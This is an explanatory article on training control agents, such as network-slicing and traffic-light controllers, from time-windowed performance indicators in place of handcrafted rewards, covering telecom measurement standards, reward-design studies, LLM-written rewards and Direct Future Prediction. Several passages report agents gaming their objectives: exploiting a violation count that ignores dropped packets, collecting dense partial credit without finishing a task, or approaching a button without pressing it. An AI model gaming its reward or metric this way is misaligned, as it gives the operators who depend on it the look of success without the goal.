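# Training control agents from time-windowed performance indicators instead of handcrafted rewards

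## What is a window-based performance indicator, and how does it differ from a reward?

A control agent is a program that observes a system and repeatedly chooses actions that change it, such as setting how much radio bandwidth a mobile network gives to each service or how long a traffic light stays green. Engineers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. That number is the reward, and in most control problems an engineer has to write the formula for it. The people who run networks and road junctions already judge them by counting faults, averaging delays and calculating success rates over a period of time. Some researchers now try to train agents from those figures, or from judgements based on them, instead of a handcrafted reward.

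### The control loop

At each time step $t$, the agent observes the system's state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and the system moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. In network slicing, for example, an operator divides one mobile network's radio capacity among services with different needs, giving each a "slice". The state could include a slice's current traffic and recent delays, and the action could set its bandwidth for the next interval. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes, and is often a neural network. A trajectory is the record of states, actions and measurements over one run. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and action.

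Standard reinforcement learning adds a reward function $R$, which returns one number, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, after each action. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs the policy could produce, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

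The return is a sum of rewards, and many reinforcement learning methods rely on this. If $V(s)$ is a policy's expected return from state $s$, then $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})]$. An algorithm can therefore judge an action from a single reward plus an estimate of the return from the next state, without waiting for the run to end.

### Indicators and windows

A performance indicator, or KPI, is a quantity that operators measure to judge a system. The window is the stretch of consecutive time steps over which they sum, average or count it.

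Mobile networks have official versions of both. *Performance Management (PM); Concept and requirements* (3GPP, 2018), a standard for the second to fourth generations of mobile networks, describes measurement as a way to check the network's configuration and locate problems as early as possible. Operators schedule "measurement jobs", each with a window called the granularity period. The equipment resets its counters, usually to zero, at the start of each period and issues a report at the end.

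The 5G rules keep this arrangement. According to iTecSpec's *Performance assurance specific operations and notifications*, a web copy of a 5G standard, a job can collect one or several KPIs, and the network may reject a request for the same KPI on the same equipment at a different granularity period. Anyone who trains an agent on a live network may therefore have to accept a window someone else chose. iTecSpec's *Definitions, abbreviations and measurement family*, from a companion standard, defines a performance indicator as data aggregated over a group of network functions, so one figure can mix the effects of decisions made in many places as well as at different times.

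The current catalogue for 5G is ETSI's *5G end to end Key Performance Indicators (KPI)* (2025). Its categories include accessibility (whether a phone can get onto the network) and energy efficiency. Every indicator must carry one of three labels: MEAN for an average of samples, RATIO for the share of cases in which something happened, or CUM for a running total. For example, the registration success rate of a network slice is a RATIO because it divides successful registrations by attempted ones.

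### Three indicators from network slicing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive RAN Slicing Control via Reward-Free Self-Finetuning Agents*, judge a slicing controller by three indicators. (RAN is the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that talks to phones over the air.)

Spectrum efficiency measures how much data the slice delivers per unit of bandwidth. If $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the set of packets that arrive during step $t$, $|p|$ the size of a packet in bits, $\tau$ the length of the step in seconds and $b_t$ the slice's bandwidth, then

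$$SE_t = \frac{\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_t} |p|}{\tau \, b_t}$$

and the indicator is the average of $SE_t$ over the window. Its unit is bits per second per hertz.

The violation count, $V = \sum_t v_t$, is the number of steps in which at least one packet misses its quality requirement, such as a limit on delay. The term $v_t$ is 1 for such a step and 0 otherwise.

The reallocation count, $C = \sum_t c_t$, is the number of steps at which the bandwidth changes, where $c_t = 1$ if $b_t \neq b_{t-1}$ and $0$ otherwise. Operators care about it because each change causes adjustments elsewhere in the network, which adds costs and can disrupt service.

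An invented window of five one-second steps shows the arithmetic. The slice had 10 MHz just before the window opened.

| Step | Bandwidth (MHz) | Data delivered (Mbit) | $SE_t$ | Late packets | $v_t$ | $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

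Mean spectrum efficiency is 23/5 = 4.6 bit/s/Hz, $V$ is 2 and $C$ is 2. The three late packets in step 2 count the same as the single late packet in step 5, because $v_t$ indicates only whether anything went wrong in step $t$.

### Where an indicator departs from a reward

The result of that window is a list, (4.6, 2, 2), giving mean efficiency, violations and reallocations. Suppose a more cautious agent had raised the bandwidth to 15 MHz at step 1 and left it there, delivering the same data with no late packets. Its mean efficiency would be 3.6, with no violations and one reallocation, so it does worse on efficiency and better on the other two. Which window is better depends on how much efficiency matters relative to violations and reallocations, and the measurements don't determine that. Li and colleagues therefore write their objective as a vector of three expected totals, with minus signs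 on the violations and the reallocations, whereas a reward function would have to fix the relative weights in advance.

The two also differ in timing. A reward follows each action, whereas a window's figure arrives after several actions and does not show which of them produced it. Some 3GPP measurements have a valid result only when the granularity period ends. Even then the result may not be final, because if a procedure starts in one period and finishes in the next, the equipment has to credit the outcome to the period in which it started. A figure for five past actions may therefore depend on something that happens during the sixth.

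Feedback varies in coarseness. In the slicing system, the agent receives a vector of measurements after every action, as well as the window totals. At the other extreme, an agent gets one signal for an entire run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du and Mannor, 2025) proposed a model that covers the range between, because a reward for every state and action is often difficult and costly to collect. The model divides a run of $H$ steps into $m$ segments and gives the agent one signal at the end of each. Setting $m = H$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and $m = 1$ gives one signal for the whole run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to very large state spaces and treats two kinds of signal, a noisy sum of the rewards in the segment and a yes-or-no outcome whose probability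 depends on that sum. Both kinds assume that every step has a reward the agent cannot see, whereas an operator's indicator need not be based on per-step rewards.

These indicators were not designed to train agents. The template for every indicator in the ETSI catalogue has fields for a name, a description, a unit, a measurement method and the object measured, but none for a target or for whether higher or lower values are better. The better direction is obvious for a success rate, but the catalogue also lists the mean number of subscribers registered to a slice, which an operator will want to know but a bandwidth controller has no clear reason to raise or lower. When an interruption leaves a result incomplete, 3GPP requires the equipment to mark it as suspect and leaves the operator to decide what to do with it, so a learning algorithm needs a rule for handling these results. A definition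 that works on a dashboard can also leave gaps for an agent to exploit, as the violation count does because it covers only packets that arrived.

The last difference is that many standard indicators have a mathematical form that does not convert easily into a reward. The three slicing indicators would convert easily, because they all happen to be sums or averages of step-by-step terms, once someone has fixed the weights and provided that the state includes the previous bandwidth (otherwise $c_t$ is not a function of state and action).

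Ratios are the most common indicators that aren't sums or averages of per-step values. Suppose 10 of 10 registrations succeed in one step and 45 of 90 in the next. The window's success rate is 55 out of 100, or 55%, while the average of the two steps' rates is 75%. Similarly, dividing the window's total data by its total bandwidth gives a spectrum efficiency of 270/60, or 4.5, rather than the 4.6 above. One of the accessibility indicators in the ETSI catalogue is even less like a sum, because it multiplies three success rates together.

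A percentile taken over a whole window can also differ from the average of the percentiles at each step. ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interfaces* (2017), a draft of the United Nations telecoms agency's requirements for 5G, defines the "user experienced data rate" as the 5% point of the distribution of user throughput, roughly the speed that at least 95% of users get. If 20 users all have 1 Mbit/s in one step and 9 Mbit/s in the next, the average of the two steps' 5% points is 5 Mbit/s, but the 5% point of the pooled readings is 1 Mbit/s. Operators have good reason to want such a figure as well as the average. In the 5G targets that Nokia (2016) summarised, average spectral efficiency for downloads in a dense city is 7.8 bit/s/Hz, while the 5th-percentile user's is 0.225 bit/s/Hz, about 35 times lower. 6G-IA (2025), an industry association,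 treats the two as separate measures in its proposals for 6G.

A third case is the indicator that records whether anything failed during the window. Once one packet has been late, further late packets in that window make no difference. The best action then depends on what has already gone wrong, which the agent can't tell from the present traffic. Liu and colleagues note a related difficulty in earlier work on yes-or-no feedback given once per run, where the best policy may be non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the past as well as the current state. An engineer can sometimes fix this by adding the running tally to the state. The tally is a single bit for "any failure so far", but more or less the whole distribution for a percentile.

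### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Researchers who drop the reward tend to call their methods reward-free, and the word has at least three meanings in the literature.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train language-model agents that does not need the environment to supply a verifiable reward. The tasks include booking flights on a website, where a form may appear to go through without showing whether each field was right. The agent starts from an expert's recorded steps, tries its own alternatives at each one, and learns from what happens next, such as an error message, without using a score.

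In work on chatbots, "reward-free" usually means that a method has no learned reward model. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, sort the methods for training language models on human preferences into two groups. Reward-based methods fit a separate model that scores answers, using pairs in which people marked one answer as better, and then run reinforcement learning against its scores. Reward-free methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjust the language model directly from the pairs. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) makes the same distinction. The flight-booking work uses the term differently, and a method can be reward-free in one sense but not the other. A team could rank an agent's runs by a handcrafted reward and train on the pairs with DPO, which would involve a reward but no reward model. It could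 also fit a reward model to human judgements in an environment that supplies no score.

Theorists use "reward-free" in another sense. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent first explores without any reward function. It then receives one or more reward functions and has to compute a near-optimal policy for each from the data it already holds, so the final policy still maximises a reward. Collecting data good enough for any possible reward takes more runs than learning for one known reward, by a factor equal to the number of states. *Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vakili, Nabiei and colleagues, 2024) even gives the agent a made-up reward while it explores, which is larger where the agent's predictions are less certain.

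Authors do not always distinguish between these. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) cites the exploration framework for the term, then applies the term to learning from demonstrations, preferences and unlabelled data. Here, "reward-free" means trained without a numerical reward from the environment or its designer. This is close to how the flight-booking work uses the term, and it is also what Li and colleagues mean in the context of network slicing.

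### From indicators to a policy

An agent can learn to predict the indicators that would follow each action, then choose the action with the most desirable forecast. An algorithm can also spread a window's score over the steps inside it, so that ordinary reinforcement learning has a reward at every step. Or the designers can label windows good or bad, or rank them in pairs, and train the policy on this preference data.

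## Why are handcrafted rewards hard to get right?

Each of these routes takes work that an engineer could avoid by writing a good reward. Writing one is difficult because a single formula has to both define the goal and guide learning. It defines the goal because training favours whatever behaviour earns the highest return, and it guides learning because the agent has no other sign of whether it is getting closer. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) compares this guidance to a trail of bread crumbs.

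### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is given only for success, for example 1 when a robot puts a cup in the right place and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write and specifies the goal exactly. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it may never succeed, and if every attempt scores 0, it can't learn which attempts came closer. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, trained agents on success alone in ten simulated two-handed tasks such as catching and stacking. The agents succeeded 1.4% of the time on average, compared with 91.8% when the same training procedure used more informative rewards.

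A dense reward gives partial credit at every step, such as points for moving a hand towards its target. Agents learn faster from it, but they may collect the partial credit and never finish the task. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) gives this conflict as one reason to learn a reward from an overall performance metric instead of writing it by hand.

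Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, ran into the problem with simulated human arms that had to point at targets and press buttons. Their reward had three terms:

$$r_t = w_{\text{bonus}} f_{\text{bonus}} - w_{\text{distance}} f_{\text{distance}} - w_{\text{effort}} f_{\text{effort}}$$

The reward combines a bonus of 1 when the arm reaches a goal state with penalties for distance from the target and muscular effort. In one typical failure, the arm moved towards the correct button but didn't press it. The team trained over 500 policies to find out which terms and weights work. They concluded that the distance term is essential for guiding movement and the bonus for finishing the task, while the effort term is optional. Few engineers could run a search that large, because each change to the design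 can take 12 to 72 hours to train with the most detailed models of muscle and bone. Adding a penalty for each unwanted behaviour is quicker, but Selder and colleagues warn that it tends to produce overly complex rewards.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add guidance to a reward without changing which policy is best. The engineer gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it looks, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each reward. In the discounted sum over a long run, these terms cancel until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. According to Selder and colleagues, designers rarely use such methods and mostly work by trial and error.

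### What practitioners do

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They studied the consequences in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty.

The world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. The true measure of performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, which is a count over a window like the indicators in the previous section. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

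The researchers tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action, and varied the algorithm's settings. If some rewards were simply better than others, their ranking would stay much the same across settings. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, which control how far the algorithm shifts its estimates after each step. The learning-rate result is more telling because changing the discount factor changes the return itself, and so can change which policy is best under a given reward, while changing the learning rate does not.

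Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 rewards tried with four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In 30 repeat runs with one of these rewards, agents spent about 139,000 training steps not hungry with the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 with A2C. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the designer has fitted the reward to one algorithm and its settings, and it may fail with others. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms less reliable, since a new algorithm may perform worse only because someone tuned the reward for the old one.

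Thirty people then designed rewards for this world. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it, and all but one were students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Participants usually made the mistake of rating how good each condition seemed and ignoring the reward the agent would accumulate over time. One participant gave +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects the +0.3 indefinitely, while one that leaves for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and getting the −1, so the best policy under this reward is never to eat. Another participant described this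 problem aloud but also submitted a reward that gave +0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty.

This tuning was unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward of 1 for each step without hunger. But 97% of participants still added guidance.

The study also found overfitting among people. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence than the computer experiments, since someone with an hour to spend may choose badly. The whole study also used one toy world, but rewards should be easier to design there, because each has only four numbers and the designers knew exactly what counted as success.

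### Weights in radio networks

In mobile networks, the terms of a reward are often the performance indicators themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based control for next-generation networks, describes a weighted sum of several indicators as a common choice. Rewards for allocating radio resources combine throughput, delay, fairness and energy use, while those for steering traffic between cells combine load balancing with penalties for handovers, in which a phone switches cells.

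Each weight sets how much one quantity counts against another in a different unit, such as bits per second per hertz against late packets, and small changes can reverse a decision. For the two invented windows from the previous section, (4.6, 2, 2) and (3.6, 0, 1), subtracting 0.3 for every violation and reallocation gives scores of 3.4 and 3.3, so the efficient agent scores higher. Subtracting 0.4 gives 3.0 and 3.2, so the cautious agent scores higher. An operator may have no idea whether a violation is worth 0.3 or 0.4. Lu and colleagues conclude that the choice and weighting of terms can substantially affect what an agent learns, including how fairly it treats users and how well it keeps to service agreements.

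Some designers use constraints instead. They choose one quantity to maximise and set limits on the others:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t v_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $v_t$ again marks a violation, and $d$ is the number of violations the operator will tolerate. The operator may be able to take $d$ directly from a service contract, but contracts don't include penalty weights. A common type of algorithm learns the weight, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy stays below the limit. The survey describes network-slicing controllers that use constraints to enforce slice limits and reduce breaches of service agreements. The operator still has to decide which indicator to maximise, and a limit on the expected number of violations allows some windows to go badly as long as others go well.

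### Goals that no per-step reward can express

For some goals, no choice of reward values works. Suppose a controller alternately sets the radio channels of cell A and its neighbour B, choosing channel 1 or 2 each time. The state shows only which cell is next. The cells interfere if they use the same channel, so the operator accepts two policies: channel 1 in A with channel 2 in B, or the reverse.

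Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rewards for using channels 1 and 2 in cell A, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ those for cell B. Starting from A, a policy that always uses channel $i$ in A and channel $j$ in B has the return

$$V_{ij} = \frac{p_i + \gamma q_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Adding up the returns of the acceptable policies gives

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \gamma(q_1 + q_2)}{1-\gamma^2} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

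The scores of the two acceptable policies always add up to the same total as the scores of the two that cause interference, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both interfering ones. If the engineer makes both acceptable policies optimal, the interfering ones become optimal too.

This is a version of an example from Abel and colleagues, who studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks. They also gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. They tried one of these on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express, so the problem isn't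 confined to contrived examples. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An operator with many sites could face that situation.

The channel problem is easy to fix by including the other cell's current channel in the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the two channels differ. This raises the question of which goals a handcrafted reward can express once the state includes more information.

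Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a precise answer. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues start from a person's preferences between histories, meaning records of what happened, and between lotteries that produce different histories with different probabilities. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if five conditions hold:

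- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, so it can shrink or erase the difference but not reverse it.

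The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee that a number $u(h)$ measures the value of each whole history $h$. A reward therefore exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom requires $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front, so each step gets a reward $r(t)$ that depends only on that step.

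The channel problem violates the fifth condition because channel 2 in cell B is the better choice after channel 1 in cell A but the worse choice after channel 2 in cell A. Success rates over a window also violate it. Five successful registrations out of 10 and 50 out of 100 both give 50%, but one failed registration before each sequence lowers the first rate to 45.5% and the second to 49.5%. Adding information to the state solves both problems, though for the success rate the state has to include running totals of attempts and successes.

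Constraints are harder to accommodate because they can break independence. Suppose an operator wants the highest efficiency with an average of at most one violation per window. Policy X has an efficiency of 4 and one violation per window, while policy Y has an efficiency of 6 and two violations. Y breaks the limit, so the operator chooses X. Now suppose the policy controls only half the windows, and the other half have an efficiency of 3 and no violations under either policy. Y now averages one violation, which is within the limit, and an efficiency of 4.5 against 3.5 for X, so the operator switches to Y. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case, and another in which a constraint breaks continuity. Adding information to the state does not help, because even a reward that depends on the whole history can only express preferences that satisfy independence and continuity.

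*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this line of work by deriving exact conditions for tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

These limits matter for indicators such as ratios and percentiles, and for hard constraints. They do not explain the failures in the practitioner study, where a correct per-step reward existed and was about as simple as a reward can be.

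### Getting a language model to write the reward

One remedy for badly handcrafted rewards is to have a language model write the reward instead. The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how it works. The language model reads the source code of the simulated environment and writes a batch of rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent with each one and measures the result. The model then receives a summary of the training, including how each term of the reward changed, and writes improved versions of the best candidate. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of the tasks it was tested on.

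Eureka needs a person to supply a fitness function, which measures success. Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove this requirement with LEARN-Opt, in which a language model writes both the metrics and the rewards from a written description of the environment and the goal. Three separately generated evaluators rank the candidates, and a majority vote picks the winner.

The researchers ran Eureka and LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five simulated tasks, and tested the final rewards with random seeds that the search had not used. The results for three of the tasks were as follows (higher is better):

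| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant", forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Robot arm, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On all five tasks, the average reward from either system did worse than the one that came with the simulator. For each system, the best of ten rewards beat the simulator's on four of the five tasks, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. Someone therefore has to run the search several times and pick the best result. The researchers made that choice using metrics they had defined by hand, so the best-of-ten figures do not show that LEARN-Opt can work without a human measure of success. Supplying those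 metrics during the search raised LEARN-Opt's average on the ant task from 5.30 to 7.01 and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 2.50 to 0.41.

ARBO, a more recent system from Li, Tan and Wang, keeps the human measure and improves the search. Eureka passes only the best candidate from each batch to the next round. ARBO's language model works as an agent with file and search tools, and it can look up all earlier candidates, including the failures, with their training curves and error messages, as well as its own notes. With 128 candidate rewards per task on the two-handed robot tasks, ARBO's best rewards led to an average success rate of 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka's. These scores are for the best candidate under a single training seed, so luck may have inflated them for both systems.

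ARBO's advantage was largest where feedback was sparse. On a simulated power grid, where the agent has to prevent blackouts for four weeks at a time, the agent trained with ARBO's reward completed more of the 16 test scenarios than any of the five rival systems, four of which completed none. On traffic lights, where information about delays arrives at every step, all the systems performed almost equally well.

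The search takes a lot of compute because the only way to evaluate a candidate reward is to train an agent with it. On the slowest robot task, which involves a kettle, training took an average of 134 minutes per candidate, so 128 candidates need about 286 hours. The quality of the language model also matters, and one without reasoning abilities produced almost no improvement.

ARBO also needs a measure of success to rank its candidates. It uses the success rate for the robot hands, the average delay for traffic lights, and an operating-cost score covering 8,064 five-minute steps for the power grid. An operator who wants a language model to write the reward therefore has to choose an indicator first. If that indicator leaves out part of the goal, the search will favour rewards that leave it out too.

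## How can an agent act on a stream of measurements without a reward?

An agent trained on a reward is tied to that one formula, whether a person or a language model wrote it. An agent can instead learn to predict how its actions change the indicators, and choose actions by comparing those predictions with what the operator currently wants. This approach goes back to Direct Future Prediction (DFP), which Dosovitskiy and Koltun introduced in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2016) and tested in the video game Doom.

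### How Direct Future Prediction works

At each step the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which consists of raw input, such as an image, and a short vector of measurements $m_t$. In a game, the measurements could be health, ammunition and the number of enemies killed. In a mobile network, they could be running totals of data delivered and late packets. The designer chooses several time offsets $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, and the agent learns to predict how much each measurement will have changed by each of them:

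$$\mathbf{f} = \langle m_{t+\tau_1} - m_t, \; \dots, \; m_{t+\tau_n} - m_t \rangle$$

The change in a running count over a window is the number of events in that window. For example, if one measurement is the number of quality violations so far, its change over the next 32 steps is the number of violations in that 32-step window.

The goal vector $\mathbf{g}$ holds a weight for each measurement at each offset, and the score of a possible future is the weighted sum

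$$u(\mathbf{f}; \mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{f}$$

A positive weight favours increases in a measurement, a negative weight favours decreases, and a weight of zero leaves it out. A neural network $F$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ predicts $\mathbf{f}$ for each possible action, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted score:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbf{g}^{\top} F(o_t, a, \mathbf{g}; \theta)$$

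To gather training data, the agent acts, at first at random, and records what happens. Once the longest offset has passed, the record contains the true changes $\mathbf{f}_i$ that followed observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$ under goal $\mathbf{g}_i$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared prediction error over $N$ such examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| F(o_i, a_i, \mathbf{g}_i; \theta) - \mathbf{f}_i \right\|^2$$

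Learning to predict later measurements is supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The recorded measurements supply the answers, so nobody has to label the examples, and a disastrous action is as useful an example as a good one. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also learn to predict, but their targets include their own estimate of the return from the next state, which may be wrong.

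The agent's later actions affect the outcome, so the network predicts what follows if the agent takes an action now and then keeps behaving as it has recently. The network also takes the goal as an input because those later actions depend on it.

Suppose a network-slicing agent can either keep a slice's bandwidth or raise it. It measures two running totals, one of spectrum efficiency summed over the steps and one of violations. With a single offset of five steps and invented forecasts, the scores are:

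| Action | Predicted change in efficiency total | Predicted change in violations | Score with g = (1, −2) | Score with g = (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep bandwidth | +23 | +2 | 19 | 17 |
| Raise bandwidth | +18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The agent keeps the bandwidth when a violation costs 2 and raises it when a violation costs 3. With a conventional reward, the operator would have to retrain the agent after changing the weight. Here the operator only changes $\mathbf{g}$. (The example holds the forecasts fixed, but in practice they could shift with $\mathbf{g}$.)

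### Results in Doom

Dosovitskiy and Koltun used four tasks. In Basic, the agent collects health kits in a square room while its health steadily falls. Navigation takes place in a maze and adds poison to avoid. In Battle and Battle 2, the agent also fights monsters and has 256 possible actions. Battle takes place in a simple maze and Battle 2 in a more complicated one. A run lasts at most 525 steps, or one minute. The agent predicts changes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead, so its longest forecast covers about 3.7 seconds.

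The comparison methods were three reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN, A3C and DSR, which was so slow that the researchers ran it only on the easiest task. In the two Battle tasks, every method pursued the same weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills. These weights formed the goal vector for DFP and the reward for the others. The average results at the end of a run were:

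| Method | Basic (health) | Navigation (health) | Battle (kills) | Battle 2 (kills) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 89.1 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| A3C | 97.5 | 59.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| DSR | 4.6 | – | – | – |
| DFP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 33.5 | 16.5 |

A DFP agent also won a track of the 2016 Visual Doom AI Competition, in which agents fought each other in unfamiliar environments. It beat the runner-up by more than 50%.

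The researchers tested which parts of the forecast mattered by removing some of them in a version of Battle with varied wall textures. The full network averaged 22.6 kills. The average fell to 17.2 when the network predicted all three measurements at only the farthest offset. When it predicted only kills, it averaged 10.3 with all six offsets and 5.0 with one. The researchers concluded that several measurements make a better training signal than a single reward.

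*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018), a later study that both researchers helped to write, weakens this conclusion. The team built a simplified DFP that predicts future sums of a single-number reward. It averaged 35.9 kills in Battle and 17.5 in Battle 2, slightly more than the original DFP. The earlier test compared three measurements with only one of them, but a single reward can combine all three. The team also raised A3C's score in Battle from 5.6 to 22.1 by changing a setting and giving it the measurements as input. Much of DFP's original lead therefore came from weak baselines, and the rest does not seem to depend on keeping the measurements separate.

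Separate measurements do make it possible to change the goal after training. Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one Battle agent with fixed weights and two with random weights that changed every run, then gave all three new goals:

| Test weights (ammunition, health, kills) | Result shown | Fixed weights in training | Random, 0 to 1 | Random, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
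| (0, 0, 1) | Kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| (1, 1, −1) | Health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The goal in the top row is the one the fixed-weight agent trained on, and the other agents did almost as well on it without knowing it in advance. The goal in the bottom row is to stay healthy, save ammunition and avoid killing. Only the agent trained with negative weights could do this, so the range of goals used in training matters.

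All three agents killed fewer monsters when the goal was kills alone than when it also included health and ammunition. A likely reason is the short horizon of 3.7 seconds. Running out of ammunition reduces kills, but often only after that window, so the agent needs a separate incentive to collect ammunition. The weights on health and ammunition therefore serve the same purpose as partial credit in a dense reward, and someone has to choose them just as carefully.

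### Steering towards a reference value

Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, also starts from measurements but does not forecast them. In this method, Prescriptive Policy Learning (PPL), the designer picks a key quantity $q(s)$, such as a spacecraft's speed of descent, and writes a formula for its reference value $\tilde{q}(s)$, the value it should ideally have in that state. Each action then receives a coefficient for how much closer it brings the quantity to the reference:

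$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{q}(s) - q(s)\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{q}(s) - q(s')\|^2\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If the craft is descending at 3 m/s and the reference is 1 m/s, slowing to 2 m/s gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while speeding up to 4 m/s gives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. Training makes actions with higher coefficients more likely.

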